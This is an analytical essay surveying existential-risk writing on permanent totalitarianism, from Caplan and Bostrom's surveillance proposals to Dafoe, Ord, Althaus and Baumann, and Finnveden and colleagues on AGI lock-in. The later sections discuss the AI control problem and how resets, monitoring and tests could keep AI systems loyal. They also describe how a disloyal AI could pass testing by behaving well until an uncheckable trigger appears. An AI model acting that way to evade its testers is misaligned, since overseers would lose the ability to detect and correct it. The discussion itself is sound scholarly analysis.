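On the political side, Caplan wants to keep many competing governments. Competition gives rulers a reason to treat people well, since people and capital can leave, and it lets countries learn from one another's policies. *The Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, a later essay from the libertarian Cato Institute, mainly argues that people could not "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere. Caplan adds that countries can gain from free trade without merging politically. He also wants historians to teach the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao as thoroughly as Hitler's, and to explain how centralised power made them possible, though he concedes that people might ignore such lectures.

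These measures are all preventive and would not help people already living under a totalitarian world state. Caplan also does not explain how countries could handle a danger that really did require worldwide enforcement.

### Does foreign comparison explain enough?

The argument depends on the claim that free neighbours did most to weaken the old regimes. Caplan gives many references for the surrounding history, but he cites no memoir, party record or survey for this claim. His own account of the Soviet Union also suggests another explanation. Khrushchev readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the party, and officials who had lived through the purges had good reason to end them, whatever they knew about living standards in America. The men who later removed Khrushchev stopped the public criticism of Stalin, though they presumably knew at least as much about the West as he did. Gorbachev fits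 Caplan's explanation better, but Caplan admits that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear.

China's case is similar. Deng in effect privatised farming in a country where Mao's Great Leap Forward had starved 30 million people. Foreign prosperity may have influenced him, but the famine was reason enough to change the policy. If memories of the last ruler's cruelty were much of the reason both countries reformed, a world state would still be vulnerable to reform, because its officials would have such memories too.

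The regime would also have to survive 40 successions in a thousand years if each ruler reigned for 25 years. With a 5 per cent chance of a reformer each time, it would have only a 13 per cent chance of surviving them all. Even a 25 per cent chance of survival would require a risk below about 3.5 per cent at each succession. In both of Caplan's main examples, the first successor to hold on to power softened the regime. His estimate for a united world therefore relies heavily on the absence of neighbours, technologies for screening officials, or rulers who live for centuries.

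Free neighbours may also help a tyrant by serving as foreign enemies. Caplan repeats Orwell's observation that such enemies keep a regime's supporters fervent, but he does not apply it to a world state, which would have none. When he previewed the chapter on Econlib in 2005, a reader named Herb Kahler defended world government by arguing that, without foreign enemies, a would-be despot would lose the usual excuse for emergency powers. The loss might not matter much, because a government can invent internal enemies, as Stalin did. But the lack of foreign enemies still works against the effect that Caplan describes, and he does not weigh one against the other.

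Caplan says less about a tyranny in one large country, and all five of his probabilities concern a world government. His main argument suggests that such a regime would either let in corrupting ideas or fall behind. This assumes it would be poorer and slower to learn than its neighbours, as twentieth-century totalitarian states were. In another footnote, Caplan says that ordinary authoritarian governments largely escape the problem, because many provide reasonable prosperity and can safely let their people see the world. A totalitarian state that grew as fast as free countries might escape it too.

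The technologies Caplan describes could have the same effect without a world government. If brain scans kept every sceptic out of the leadership, or if the ruler never aged, a large country could trade with free neighbours and copy their inventions at much less risk to the regime. Its people might be trapped for as long as the subjects of a world state. But the rest of humanity would still be free, so on Bostrom's definition this would not be an existential catastrophe unless the country later dominated the others.

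### One chapter in twenty-two

*The totalitarian threat* is much fuller than Bostrom's short entries of 2002. It takes up 16 pages (504 to 519), and about half of its 27 references are histories or studies of dictatorship. It is the last of the book's 22 chapters and one of the shorter ones. The 13 chapters on particular risks average about 24 pages, with 38 for Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI and 48 for the one on nuclear terrorism.

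In their introduction, the editors listed worldwide tyrannies among the possible global catastrophes, called totalitarianism potentially existential, and expected it to become more prominent over the longer term. Caplan, who wrote the chapter on it, was an outsider among the contributors. He told readers of Econlib (2005) that most of the others were natural scientists who studied "things like asteroids, nanotech, and nuclear war", and that only a few essays would come from social scientists.

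Reviewers showed more interest in the book's other subjects. Baum (2009), reviewing *Global Catastrophic Risks* in *Risk Analysis*, surveyed every chapter and gave totalitarianism one sentence. He was particularly glad that the editors had included AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support for research, and he thought biodiversity was the most glaring omission. Bayesian Investor called the AI chapter "probably the most important". A review in *Disaster Prevention and Management* mentioned asteroids, hostile AI, climate change, nuclear terrorism and an alien invasion, but not totalitarianism.

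One reviewer, Craig Lerner, a law professor at Caplan's university, imagined permanent slavery under a "genetically enhanced Stalin or supercharged computer" and wrote that extinction would be a blessing by comparison. Treder (2009), in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks*, quotes the passage and complains that Lerner gave too much of his review to scepticism about global warming.

After reading the finished book, Caplan wrote on Econlib that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause. He repeated his 5 per cent estimate and said a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people thought. But he also said that he had never lost a night's sleep over it, and that any reader who now feared for their own future was taking him too seriously.

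## Surveillance and global government as protection and as danger, 2013 to 2019

In the decade after Caplan's chapter, Bostrom continued to treat world government as both a possible defence against dangerous technology and a possible catastrophe. He mentioned the defence briefly in 2013, with a warning, then devoted a whole paper to it in 2019 that included only short warnings.

### Tyranny in the classification of 2013

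Bostrom's 2013 paper replaces his 2002 categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four others. In human extinction, intelligent life from Earth dies out before it reaches technological maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed" and yields only a small part of the possible good. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

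As in 2002, a world tyranny can belong to the second class or the third, depending on whether the rulers halt technology early or late, but tyranny no longer has its own entry. A global regime that blocks technical change appears in half a sentence, as an example of how progress might level off. An endnote adds that surveillance and "neurochemical manipulation" might make such a regime impossible to overthrow. For flawed realisation, the main text gives the examples of machines that lack consciousness and minds that are less happy than they could have been. The repressive totalitarian regime of 2002 is now in another endnote.

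Yet the same paper names totalitarianism among the important subjects that researchers might avoid. Bostrom feared that new money would go to minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods, while totalitarianism, machine superintelligence and synthetic biology would require scholars to change direction. He was right that changing direction is inconvenient, and his own paper neglects totalitarianism.

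Bostrom also gives a reason to doubt that any tyranny could be permanent. He argues that the longer the period one considers, the more likely it is that a plateau will end, either in a rise to maturity or in collapse. A regime could avoid this only if its methods of control removed nearly every source of change, and he does not estimate how likely that is.

He was more direct about the dangers of protective measures. He wrote that some future threats might require each state to monitor every significant group or individual in its territory. But without adequate safeguards, coordination strong enough to monitor the entire world population would create "its own very significant existential risks", including a repressive totalitarian regime. He also warned that people could use speculative fears to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies and limits on civil liberties. Eight years later,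 Cremer and Kemp accused the field of taking too little account of this "response risk".

### Who holds the machine, and what the machine wants

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made AI the field's leading subject. One of its central terms is "decisive strategic advantage", which the wiki entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines as superiority sufficient for complete world domination. According to the entry, whether someone has such an advantage depends on everyone else's position, so a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might be useless for that today.

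In the book, the likelihood of such an advantage depends largely on how quickly machines progress from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes decades, rivals can copy the leader, buy its products or steal its methods. If it takes days or weeks, a project only a few months ahead may finish before anyone else has started. In Bostrom's fast scenario, rivals have too little time to act on news of a breakthrough, whereas Caplan had dismissed a sudden conquest because he thought such news would spread too quickly.

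A project with a decisive advantage could establish a singleton, though it might choose not to. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to subdue the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent machine would be less likely to hold back, because it might not have a human government's aversion to risk or internal disagreements.

This leaves open whether the machine would obey anyone. Bostrom separates two problems. The people who pay for the project must make sure that its developers serve their interests, and the project must make sure that the machine does what the project intends. He thinks the first problem is familiar and ordinary management can handle it, but he considers the second, which he calls the control problem, new. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's reasoning, says his main conclusion about control is that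 the machine's values need to be designed, because a superintelligence would probably find ways around any confinement.

The book's proportions follow from that judgement. Six of its fifteen chapters concern what a superintelligent machine would want or how people might control it, and none deals mainly with the people who would give it orders. Bostrom does note that even a machine built only to answer questions could give its operator a decisive advantage, which the operator might use illegitimately. But his most developed answer again concerns the machine's values. He discusses a proposal to build an AI that would do what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and had thought longer. One attraction is that no small group would then decide everyone's future, so people would have less reason to fight over who builds it.

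That solution works only if the winning team chooses to install it. A team that wanted to rule could solve the control problem perfectly and give the machine the team's own wishes instead. To address this danger from people, Bostrom proposes collaboration and a principle that superintelligence should benefit all of humanity. According to one argument in *Superintelligence 28: Collaboration*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, collaboration would also have to start early and bind the parties so tightly that none could seize power by cheating. The book does not explain how to bind them.

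### The urn of inventions

Five years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom widened his focus from one technology to all technologies. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

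Bostrom's main illustration starts with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. The American government might have closed every physics department, but scientists elsewhere would have made the same discovery. After a few cities had burned, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informants, raided homes and executed offenders on the spot. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, order breaks down and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

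The hypothesis itself is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world with three features, all of which the present one has:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
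- **Limited global governance.** No dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests conflict.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and governments pursue money, power or status, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Such a death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, as a share of population, but humanity could recover from it. He mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis, which concerns existential catastrophe, but uses the looser one.

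He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four ways it could be true.

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful, well-coordinated users miss | A physics experiment converts the Earth into "strange matter" |
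| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to use a destructive ability | Whichever nuclear power strikes first escapes retaliation |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | The same emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3 |

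Type 2a counts against the framing claim because the danger comes from rivalry between states, and the technology only changes what each has to gain. In an endnote, Bostrom applies this to AI. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. But he treats the rivalry as a given. He does not examine which governments or companies benefit from it, or what might restrain them other than an authority above them all.

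### The four responses

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. Humanity could restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective policing, or establish effective global governance.

He rejects a general halt to invention. It would mean permanent stagnation, which is an existential catastrophe by his definition. He favours slowing particularly dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development. This can gain time, but it cannot help for long if the defence is much harder to build than the weapon.

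Bostrom suggests that changing motives enough to halve the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be one, a hundred or many thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is a tenth of the range if the uncertainty covers three orders of magnitude and a twentieth if it covers six.

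The remaining options are policing and governance. Better policing could stop a lone bomb-maker but not a government with a reason to strike first, so Bostrom also wants an institution able to forbid all states from using the weapon. A technology that let one person start a pandemic and kill billions would require both. Even one country without continuous surveillance would then endanger everyone. A state that refused because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates.

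### The freedom tag

Bostrom illustrates such policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify the wearer's movements and surroundings in real time. The programs send recordings that look suspicious to a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station", who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can watch them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse.

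Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, everyone in the world could wear a tag for less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. He expects savings on ordinary crime to exceed the cost.

The names are deliberately Orwellian, to remind readers of the full range of uses for such a system, according to an endnote. In a less centralised version, described in another endnote, the system sends an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens and alerts the authorities only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

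Governments might also lock up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. That could put about a hundred innocent people in prison for each real plotter, and Bostrom expects the public would strongly support it after losing a few great cities.

### What Bostrom concedes, and whether he recommends it

Bostrom lists several drawbacks of surveillance and global governance, though he says he will write "almost nothing" about them because people already know them well. Stronger social control could protect despots from rebellion. Surveillance could let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything provocative. As in 2006, he warns that a world government that went bad would have no rivals to correct it, which could mean "game over for political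 progress".

Bostrom concedes in an endnote that AI could make it easier for rulers to kill much of their own population to keep power or gain resources. Today this usually backfires because it provokes revolts and wrecks the economy, but a centralised AI police force could suppress the revolts and robots could replace the workers. He adds that the same machines would weaken the motive, since the ruler could keep power without massacres and feed everyone from a small share of a much richer economy. That may explain why such a ruler would not kill people, but it does not show how they could remove him, which is what matters for a permanent tyranny.

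He also considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving it switched off, because a dangerous discovery might come with only hours or days of warning and the system would take years to build. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that could be used for oppression as soon as someone switched it on. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system operates and revealing only the information needed for each decision. He thinks cryptography might make this possible, but leaves how likely it is to work in practice to further study.

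Bostrom argues that building a well-meant system might lower the total risk even if the system itself carried a serious risk of totalitarianism. A careful project begun in calm times could forestall a worse one that frightened governments would begin in a crisis. But the first project could also serve as a model for the second, and he acknowledges in another endnote that a system with democratic safeguards might inspire copies without them.

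Bostrom concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason in their favour that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He explicitly offers no judgement on the balance of all the arguments and does not recommend surveillance overall, although headlines in April 2019 presented it as his plan to save humanity.

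The paper is less neutral than this suggests. Its opening list of policy implications states that a general defence against easily made weapons would need real-time worldwide surveillance, and that in some scenarios the system would have to be in place before the weapon existed. The argument also does not require the ruling authority to be legitimate. Bostrom writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" for one superpower to become dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else. The complicity claim is wrong if it means that he called for a surveillance state, but he did give future governments an argument for one.

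### A global state as a source of risk

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, responded to the paper in 2022. He set aside the usual objections about freedom and argued that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk.

Tabarrok's first argument is that such a state must stay in power before it can protect anyone, so it would suppress opponents whatever its original purpose. He thinks that at least 15 per cent of the world's people might strongly resist such an intrusive government. If it killed them, it would reach Bostrom's threshold for devastation. It would also have reason to ban harmless inventions as well as dangerous ones, because new industries create new groups with money and political demands. These bans could lead to permanent stagnation.

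Tabarrok's second argument concerns the government's own arsenal. It would need superior weapons to conquer or deter every existing state, and powerful AI to watch everyone. Bostrom himself suggests that a global authority might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to rebuild its own. Tabarrok expects it to also search for destructive inventions while denying others the means to develop defences.

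Tabarrok also argues that Bostrom confuses the ability to reduce risk with the will to do it. He denies that governments fail to solve common problems mainly because they lack power. Many governments could stop subsidising fossil fuels and wasteful farming at any time, but they continue because the subsidies benefit well-organised groups. He argues that a world government would face the same pressures, with more money to hand out and no competitors.

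As an alternative, Tabarrok wants rapid progress on many fronts, so that inventors find antidotes in time. Cheap vaccines or better masks could defeat an engineered virus without surveillance. Readers who defended Bostrom replied that his first type of vulnerability assumes that no such defence is available, since otherwise devastation would not be the default outcome. Tabarrok answered that this makes surveillance necessary by definition. Bostrom's defenders also pointed out that inventing a vaccine is much quicker than vaccinating the world, and that an attacker needs to succeed only once.

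The defenders have the better case on antidotes, because nothing guarantees that a defence will arrive in time or cost little enough. Tabarrok's case is stronger on the state. When one defender suggested that intense surveillance might be needed only for a dangerous period, Tabarrok replied that this requires a reliable way to take the powers back, and Bostrom's paper contains none. But Tabarrok's conclusion that total risk would rise also rests on judgement. States have killed enormous numbers of their own people, as he says, but no one has observed a world state, and he does not estimate how much protection it would provide.

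### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows which quantities decide the matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some invention causes a catastrophe in the next century, and that worldwide surveillance would cut it to 4 per cent. Suppose the system also adds a chance *t* of permanent tyranny, and that the two disasters never occur together. The system is worth having, on these terms alone, if:

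*t* × loss from tyranny < 6% × loss from the catastrophe

If the two losses are equal, the break-even point is 6 per cent. Changing the assumptions moves it a long way.

| Invented assumptions | Highest acceptable *t* |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe risk falls from 10% to 4%, and both disasters are equally bad | 6% |
| The state's own weapons cancel half of that benefit, so the risk falls only to 7% | 3% |
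| The risk falls to 4%, but the catastrophe is only a tenth as bad as permanent tyranny | 0.6% |

The second row shows a mild form of Tabarrok's objection. If the state's weapons cancelled the whole benefit, no added chance of tyranny would be acceptable.

The third row shows a problem in Bostrom's paper. He counts some disasters short of existential catastrophe as devastation, arguing that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the destruction of whole regions. But humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, whereas a permanent world tyranny is an existential catastrophe by his own definition. Anyone who gives existential risks the priority he gave them in 2013 should accept only a very small chance of such a tyranny to prevent a disaster that humanity would survive.

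For comparison, Caplan's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of lasting totalitarianism in a united world covers a thousand years, or about 2.8 per cent a century if the risk is spread evenly. That rate would pass the first test, barely pass the second and clearly fail the third. Caplan's estimate did not assume that everyone would wear a surveillance camera.

Narrower measures are much easier to justify. Bostrom suggests starting with background checks for staff in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody needs a private machine. Tabarrok doubts that regulators can reliably identify the dangerous technologies, and expects law-abiding users to obey the rules while the most dangerous states ignore them. Even so, a measure that lowered the catastrophe risk only from 10 to 9.5 per cent would be worthwhile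 in the equal-loss case if it added less than half a percentage point of tyranny risk, and checks on laboratory staff are of very little use to a would-be dictator. But as Bostrom says, these narrower measures protect against only some inventions, and perhaps only for a time.

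## Dictators, dystopia and lock-in, 2018 to 2022

The year before Bostrom published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Allan Dafoe, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, listed what similar surveillance could do for a dictator. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018) names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI: "robust totalitarianism", war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals conflict with human values, and a gradual loss of values as everyone competes for power and wealth. Dafoe gives no probabilities for these risks and warns that his focus on extreme risks does not mean they are likely. Over the next four years, other writers in the field asked what sort of person would become such a dictator and whether the regime could outlast its founder.

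### Machines in place of willing soldiers

Dafoe names four capabilities: lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and sensors and digital records that cover nearly everything people do. He thinks these could shift power from the public to elites, and especially to leaders, so that even democracies might become totalitarian.

Search queries, emails, phone locations and face recognition might soon reveal a person's behaviour, intentions and friends, and a state could use this information to find and disrupt groups that oppose it. A dictator who wants to crush a protest has always needed willing officers and soldiers, and Dafoe points out that their consent has historically been one check on leaders. Caplan had imagined brain scans that would expose disloyal officials, whereas autonomous weapons would reduce the number of loyal people a ruler needs.

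AI could also help citizens. A personal AI adviser could make politics easier to follow, and better coordination tools could let a voter promise to support a third party if 40 per cent of the electorate did the same. But Dafoe suspects a good political adviser would need almost human-level AI and so would arrive late. If he is right, governments will have new AI tools well before citizens do.

The agenda bears on all three forms of the charge against the field. Dafoe describes a race in which governments and companies sacrifice safety, accountability and democracy to get ahead, and he expects a few very large firms to take most of the profits. He therefore treats power as a present cause of danger, which the field seldom does according to the framing claim. He also accepts that preventing catastrophe might require "concentration of power and authority", which supports the complicity claim.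 But he asks which arrangement would infringe least on people's freedom, and suggests cryptography that could search data for crimes without exposing the rest.

Dafoe's passages on surveillance, repression and persuasion fill one page out of 53, and they mostly propose questions for others to answer. He thinks the field should learn from political scientists and recruit them instead of trying to "reinvent good governance", and he admits that hardly anyone has applied their work to AI. Hobson and Corry later made a similar complaint about the field's reading. Dafoe also considers questions about domestic politics less relevant if human-level AI arrives within ten years, which is an odd exception because a government could misuse cameras and drones long before then.

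### Ord's three dystopias

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord classes permanent tyranny as one of what he calls unrecoverable dystopias, in which civilisation survives but remains stuck in a terrible state. He divides these by whether the people living in them want them. In an enforced dystopia, a small group imposes the arrangement it wants on everyone else, as in Orwell's *1984*. In an undesired dystopia, hardly anyone wants the arrangement, but people cannot coordinate to get out. Assadi's evolutionary future and Dafoe's loss of values through competition could both end this way. In a desired dystopia, people want the world they have but are badly mistaken, perhaps because they have permanently given up technology that would have made their lives much better.

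Bostrom's categories of 2002 and 2013 separated tyrannies by how advanced their technology was when progress stopped. Ord classifies regimes by how they relate to their subjects, which is closer to what people ordinarily mean by tyranny. In his scheme, removing every would-be dictator would still leave two of the three routes open.

Ord's table of risks for the coming century has no row for dystopia. He gives unaligned AI a chance of 1 in 10 and engineered pandemics 1 in 30. Dystopia presumably belongs with the other human-made risks, which share a row at 1 in 50. If so, the combined risk from all three kinds of dystopia is at most a fifth of the risk he assigns to unaligned AI.

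### The people who seek absolute power

An enforced dystopia needs someone who wants to enforce it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, examine the personalities of such people. They use four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- **Machiavellianism:** manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with little concern for morality.
- **Narcissism:** an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
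- **Psychopathy:** boldness and impulsiveness with little empathy or guilt.
- **Sadism:** pleasure in other people's pain.

Everyone has these traits to some degree, but David Althaus and Tobias Baumann use "malevolent" only for people who score very high on at least some of them. Such people tend to want power more than others, and their willingness to deceive can help them get it. Political disorder increases this advantage, because a contender who is willing to betray or murder rivals will probably beat one who is reluctant to.

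Althaus and Baumann's main cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on his old comrades and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims, Mao enjoyed watching torture, and Hitler had the hangings of the 1944 plotters filmed. They contrast these men with rulers who rose in fairly autocratic systems but governed less cruelly, such as Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. Khrushchev and Gorbachev make a better comparison, since they broadly shared Stalin's ideology and ruled the same state but did far less harm.

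Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that this proves little. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and power may corrupt people who were ordinary when they gained it. They even think that extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than the personalities of individual leaders. They focus on personality, perhaps reasonably, because tens of millions of people already oppose those ideologies or defend the rule of law, so extra effort there may achieve less.

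### Screening leaders

The intervention they discuss most is a test for malevolence that candidates cannot cheat. Questionnaires are useless against a clever liar, and prison studies mislead because they cover people who got caught. The standard checklist for psychopathy also counts impulsiveness towards the score, whereas the most dangerous leader would be callous and self-controlled. Experienced politicians are poor judges too. Churchill, for example, said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he himself was probably right to trust Stalin.

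Althaus and Baumann suggest interviewing former associates and perhaps one day measuring brain responses to other people's pain. They compare such screening to the checks governments already make before granting access to top-secret information. If voters trusted such a test, everyone would know the result and the accused could not dismiss it as slander.

Althaus and Baumann note that any real test would make errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 1,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag nine malevolent candidates and about 50 others, so only about 15 per cent of the people flagged would be malevolent. A positive result might justify a closer look at a candidate, but not a ban. Althaus and Baumann also mention the danger that a government could falsify results to disqualify its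 opponents.

For the further future, Althaus and Baumann propose screening the first people whose minds are copied into a computer and anyone whose judgements will train a powerful AI. They also consider genetic selection. If parents or clinics choose among embryos anyway, they could avoid those with the highest genetic scores for dark traits, such as the top 1 per cent. Althaus and Baumann share Caplan's fear that a state could use the same technology to breed obedience. A regime might label rebelliousness "antisocial" and select against it, which could enable extreme totalitarianism. They conclude that campaigning publicly for genetic selection would be premature.

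Their more conventional suggestions include promoting democracy, reducing political instability, rewarding cooperation between parties and electing more women, since dark traits are more common among men. They concede that the best political remedies, such as the separation of powers, may already exist. The essay led the career advisers at 80,000 Hours to take up the subject. The organisation's *Risks from malevolent actors* cites the essay and rates work on the problem "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

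### From a longer life to a lasting goal

Althaus and Baumann's worst case is a Hitler or Stalin who has obedient AI and can live for ever by copying his mind into a computer. They quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who said in a January 2020 interview that the rise of fascism and Stalinism was perhaps a bigger event than the invention of nuclear weapons. MacAskill reasoned that, to last for ever, an ideology only has to stay in power until some technology makes the current rulers or values permanent.

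MacAskill devoted a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to this possibility, which he calls value lock-in. He writes that rulers have long tried to extend their lives, among them Qin Shi Huang, the first emperor of China, who sought an elixir of immortality. AI might allow such a ruler's goals to outlast him, because machines could continue to pursue them after his death. Software does not age, and anyone who controls it can copy it.

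People in the field had been making this claim without much detailed support. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky admitted that his account of societies stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it, though he linked to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) supplied the longer argument, and the research group Forethought republished it in 2023.

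Finnveden and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Without assuming superintelligence, they claim that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The goal could be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons, honour a particular religion or do whatever some group of people would have wanted, so it need not be cruel.

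Ord defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues find this hard to apply when a system's guards could change it but were designed never to want to. They instead call a feature locked in when its long-run outcome, previously uncertain, becomes much more predictable. An observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations would then expect the feature to persist. *What is lock-in* summarises an earlier, narrower definition that Riedel gave in Bostrom's terms, under which an AGI singleton with stable values has locked those values in.

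### How to store a ruler's wishes

The argument begins with the claim that AGI could preserve far more information about founders' views than past records do. The writers of the Bible, for example, left too little for us to know what they would think about a modern invention. If scientists learned to copy whole brains into computers, a founder's mind could keep answering questions about new situations. Without that technology, an AI could spend years discussing hard cases with the founders and store what it learned.

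Computers can protect such a record by keeping several copies and going by the majority. Suppose there are three copies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a particular error. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail together:

P(majority wrong) = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

Three copies reduce the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, and five reduce it to about 1 in 100,000. The system can then repair the faulty copy and start again. Running each step of a calculation on several machines can protect it in a similar way, and the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

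This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also have to spread its records around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase them.

### How to enforce them after the ruler's death

A record of a leader's wishes has no effect if nobody obeys them. Stalin's views were well documented, but his successors still softened his regime. Finnveden and colleagues propose replacing such successors with AI systems that share the institution's goal.

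This requires solving the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. No complete solution exists, but they argue that an institution which already dominated the world would face an easier version. Human-level systems would be enough, and the institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could forbid competitors from building faster AI. Small differences from the founders' values might also be acceptable, since someone who wanted to preserve a set of values might prefer one imperfect transfer to an AI over a new imperfect transfer to every human generation.

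An AI that started out loyal might change as it learned. The institution could guard against this by regularly resetting its systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and let them compare their conclusions. Other systems would monitor any AIs that had to keep learning and test them in simulated crises.

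Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that testing could miss a disloyal AI that behaves well until it sees a signal its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The testers would then need to supervise the AI whenever something so unusual appeared, or understand its internal workings well enough to see the plan. It is uncertain whether future systems will be that transparent, though an institution could choose its systems partly for their transparency.

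If some arguments still made the AI systems doubt their instructions, the institution could prevent them from hearing those arguments. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy, technology and social change altogether. This stagnation would help keep the AI systems obedient, as Caplan had expected it to do with a world state's officials.

### The old causes of collapse

These steps answer most of the causes that Caplan and others give for the fall or softening of past regimes.

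| Cause | Example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign invasion | Nazi Germany, the Aztec empire | The institution already dominates the world |
| A successor with different aims | Khrushchev, Deng | Stored values and AI systems that return to them |
| Officials who lose faith | The late Soviet party, on Caplan's account | AI officials that share the goal and undergo constant tests |
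| Soldiers who join or permit a coup | Many military takeovers | Automated forces |
| A popular revolt | Revolutions against weak states | Surveillance and a vast advantage in force |

One problem with Caplan's estimate is that his regime would have to survive dozens of changes of leader. The safeguard against a successor with different aims also removes this problem, because an institution run by copies of the same AI would never change leader, provided that resets and tests worked.

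The last row depends on cost. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning a human-level AI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight advanced chips that together probably matched or exceeded a human brain in raw computing speed. At that price, watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or seven times the world's output. But Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would fall to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion after a decade. The lower figure is about $290 a person, roughly twice the price of Bostrom's freedom tag. AGI would probably also make the world much richer.

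They doubt that an institution would need to watch everyone so closely, though it would have to keep others from building powerful weapons or escaping into space to found a rival. It might have no reason to censor criticism, because its machines would stay loyal whatever the public thought. Such a regime could look more tolerant than the Soviet Union and still be much harder to remove.

### What could still end the regime

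Natural disasters pose little danger to the institution. Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe at about 1 in 10,000 a century, so even a civilisation no sturdier than ours would survive for a million years on average if that were the only risk. An AI civilisation could last longer, because germs would not affect it and nuclear power could keep it running if a volcano or asteroid filled the sky with dust. After about a billion years the Sun would make the Earth uninhabitable, and the institution would have to move into space.

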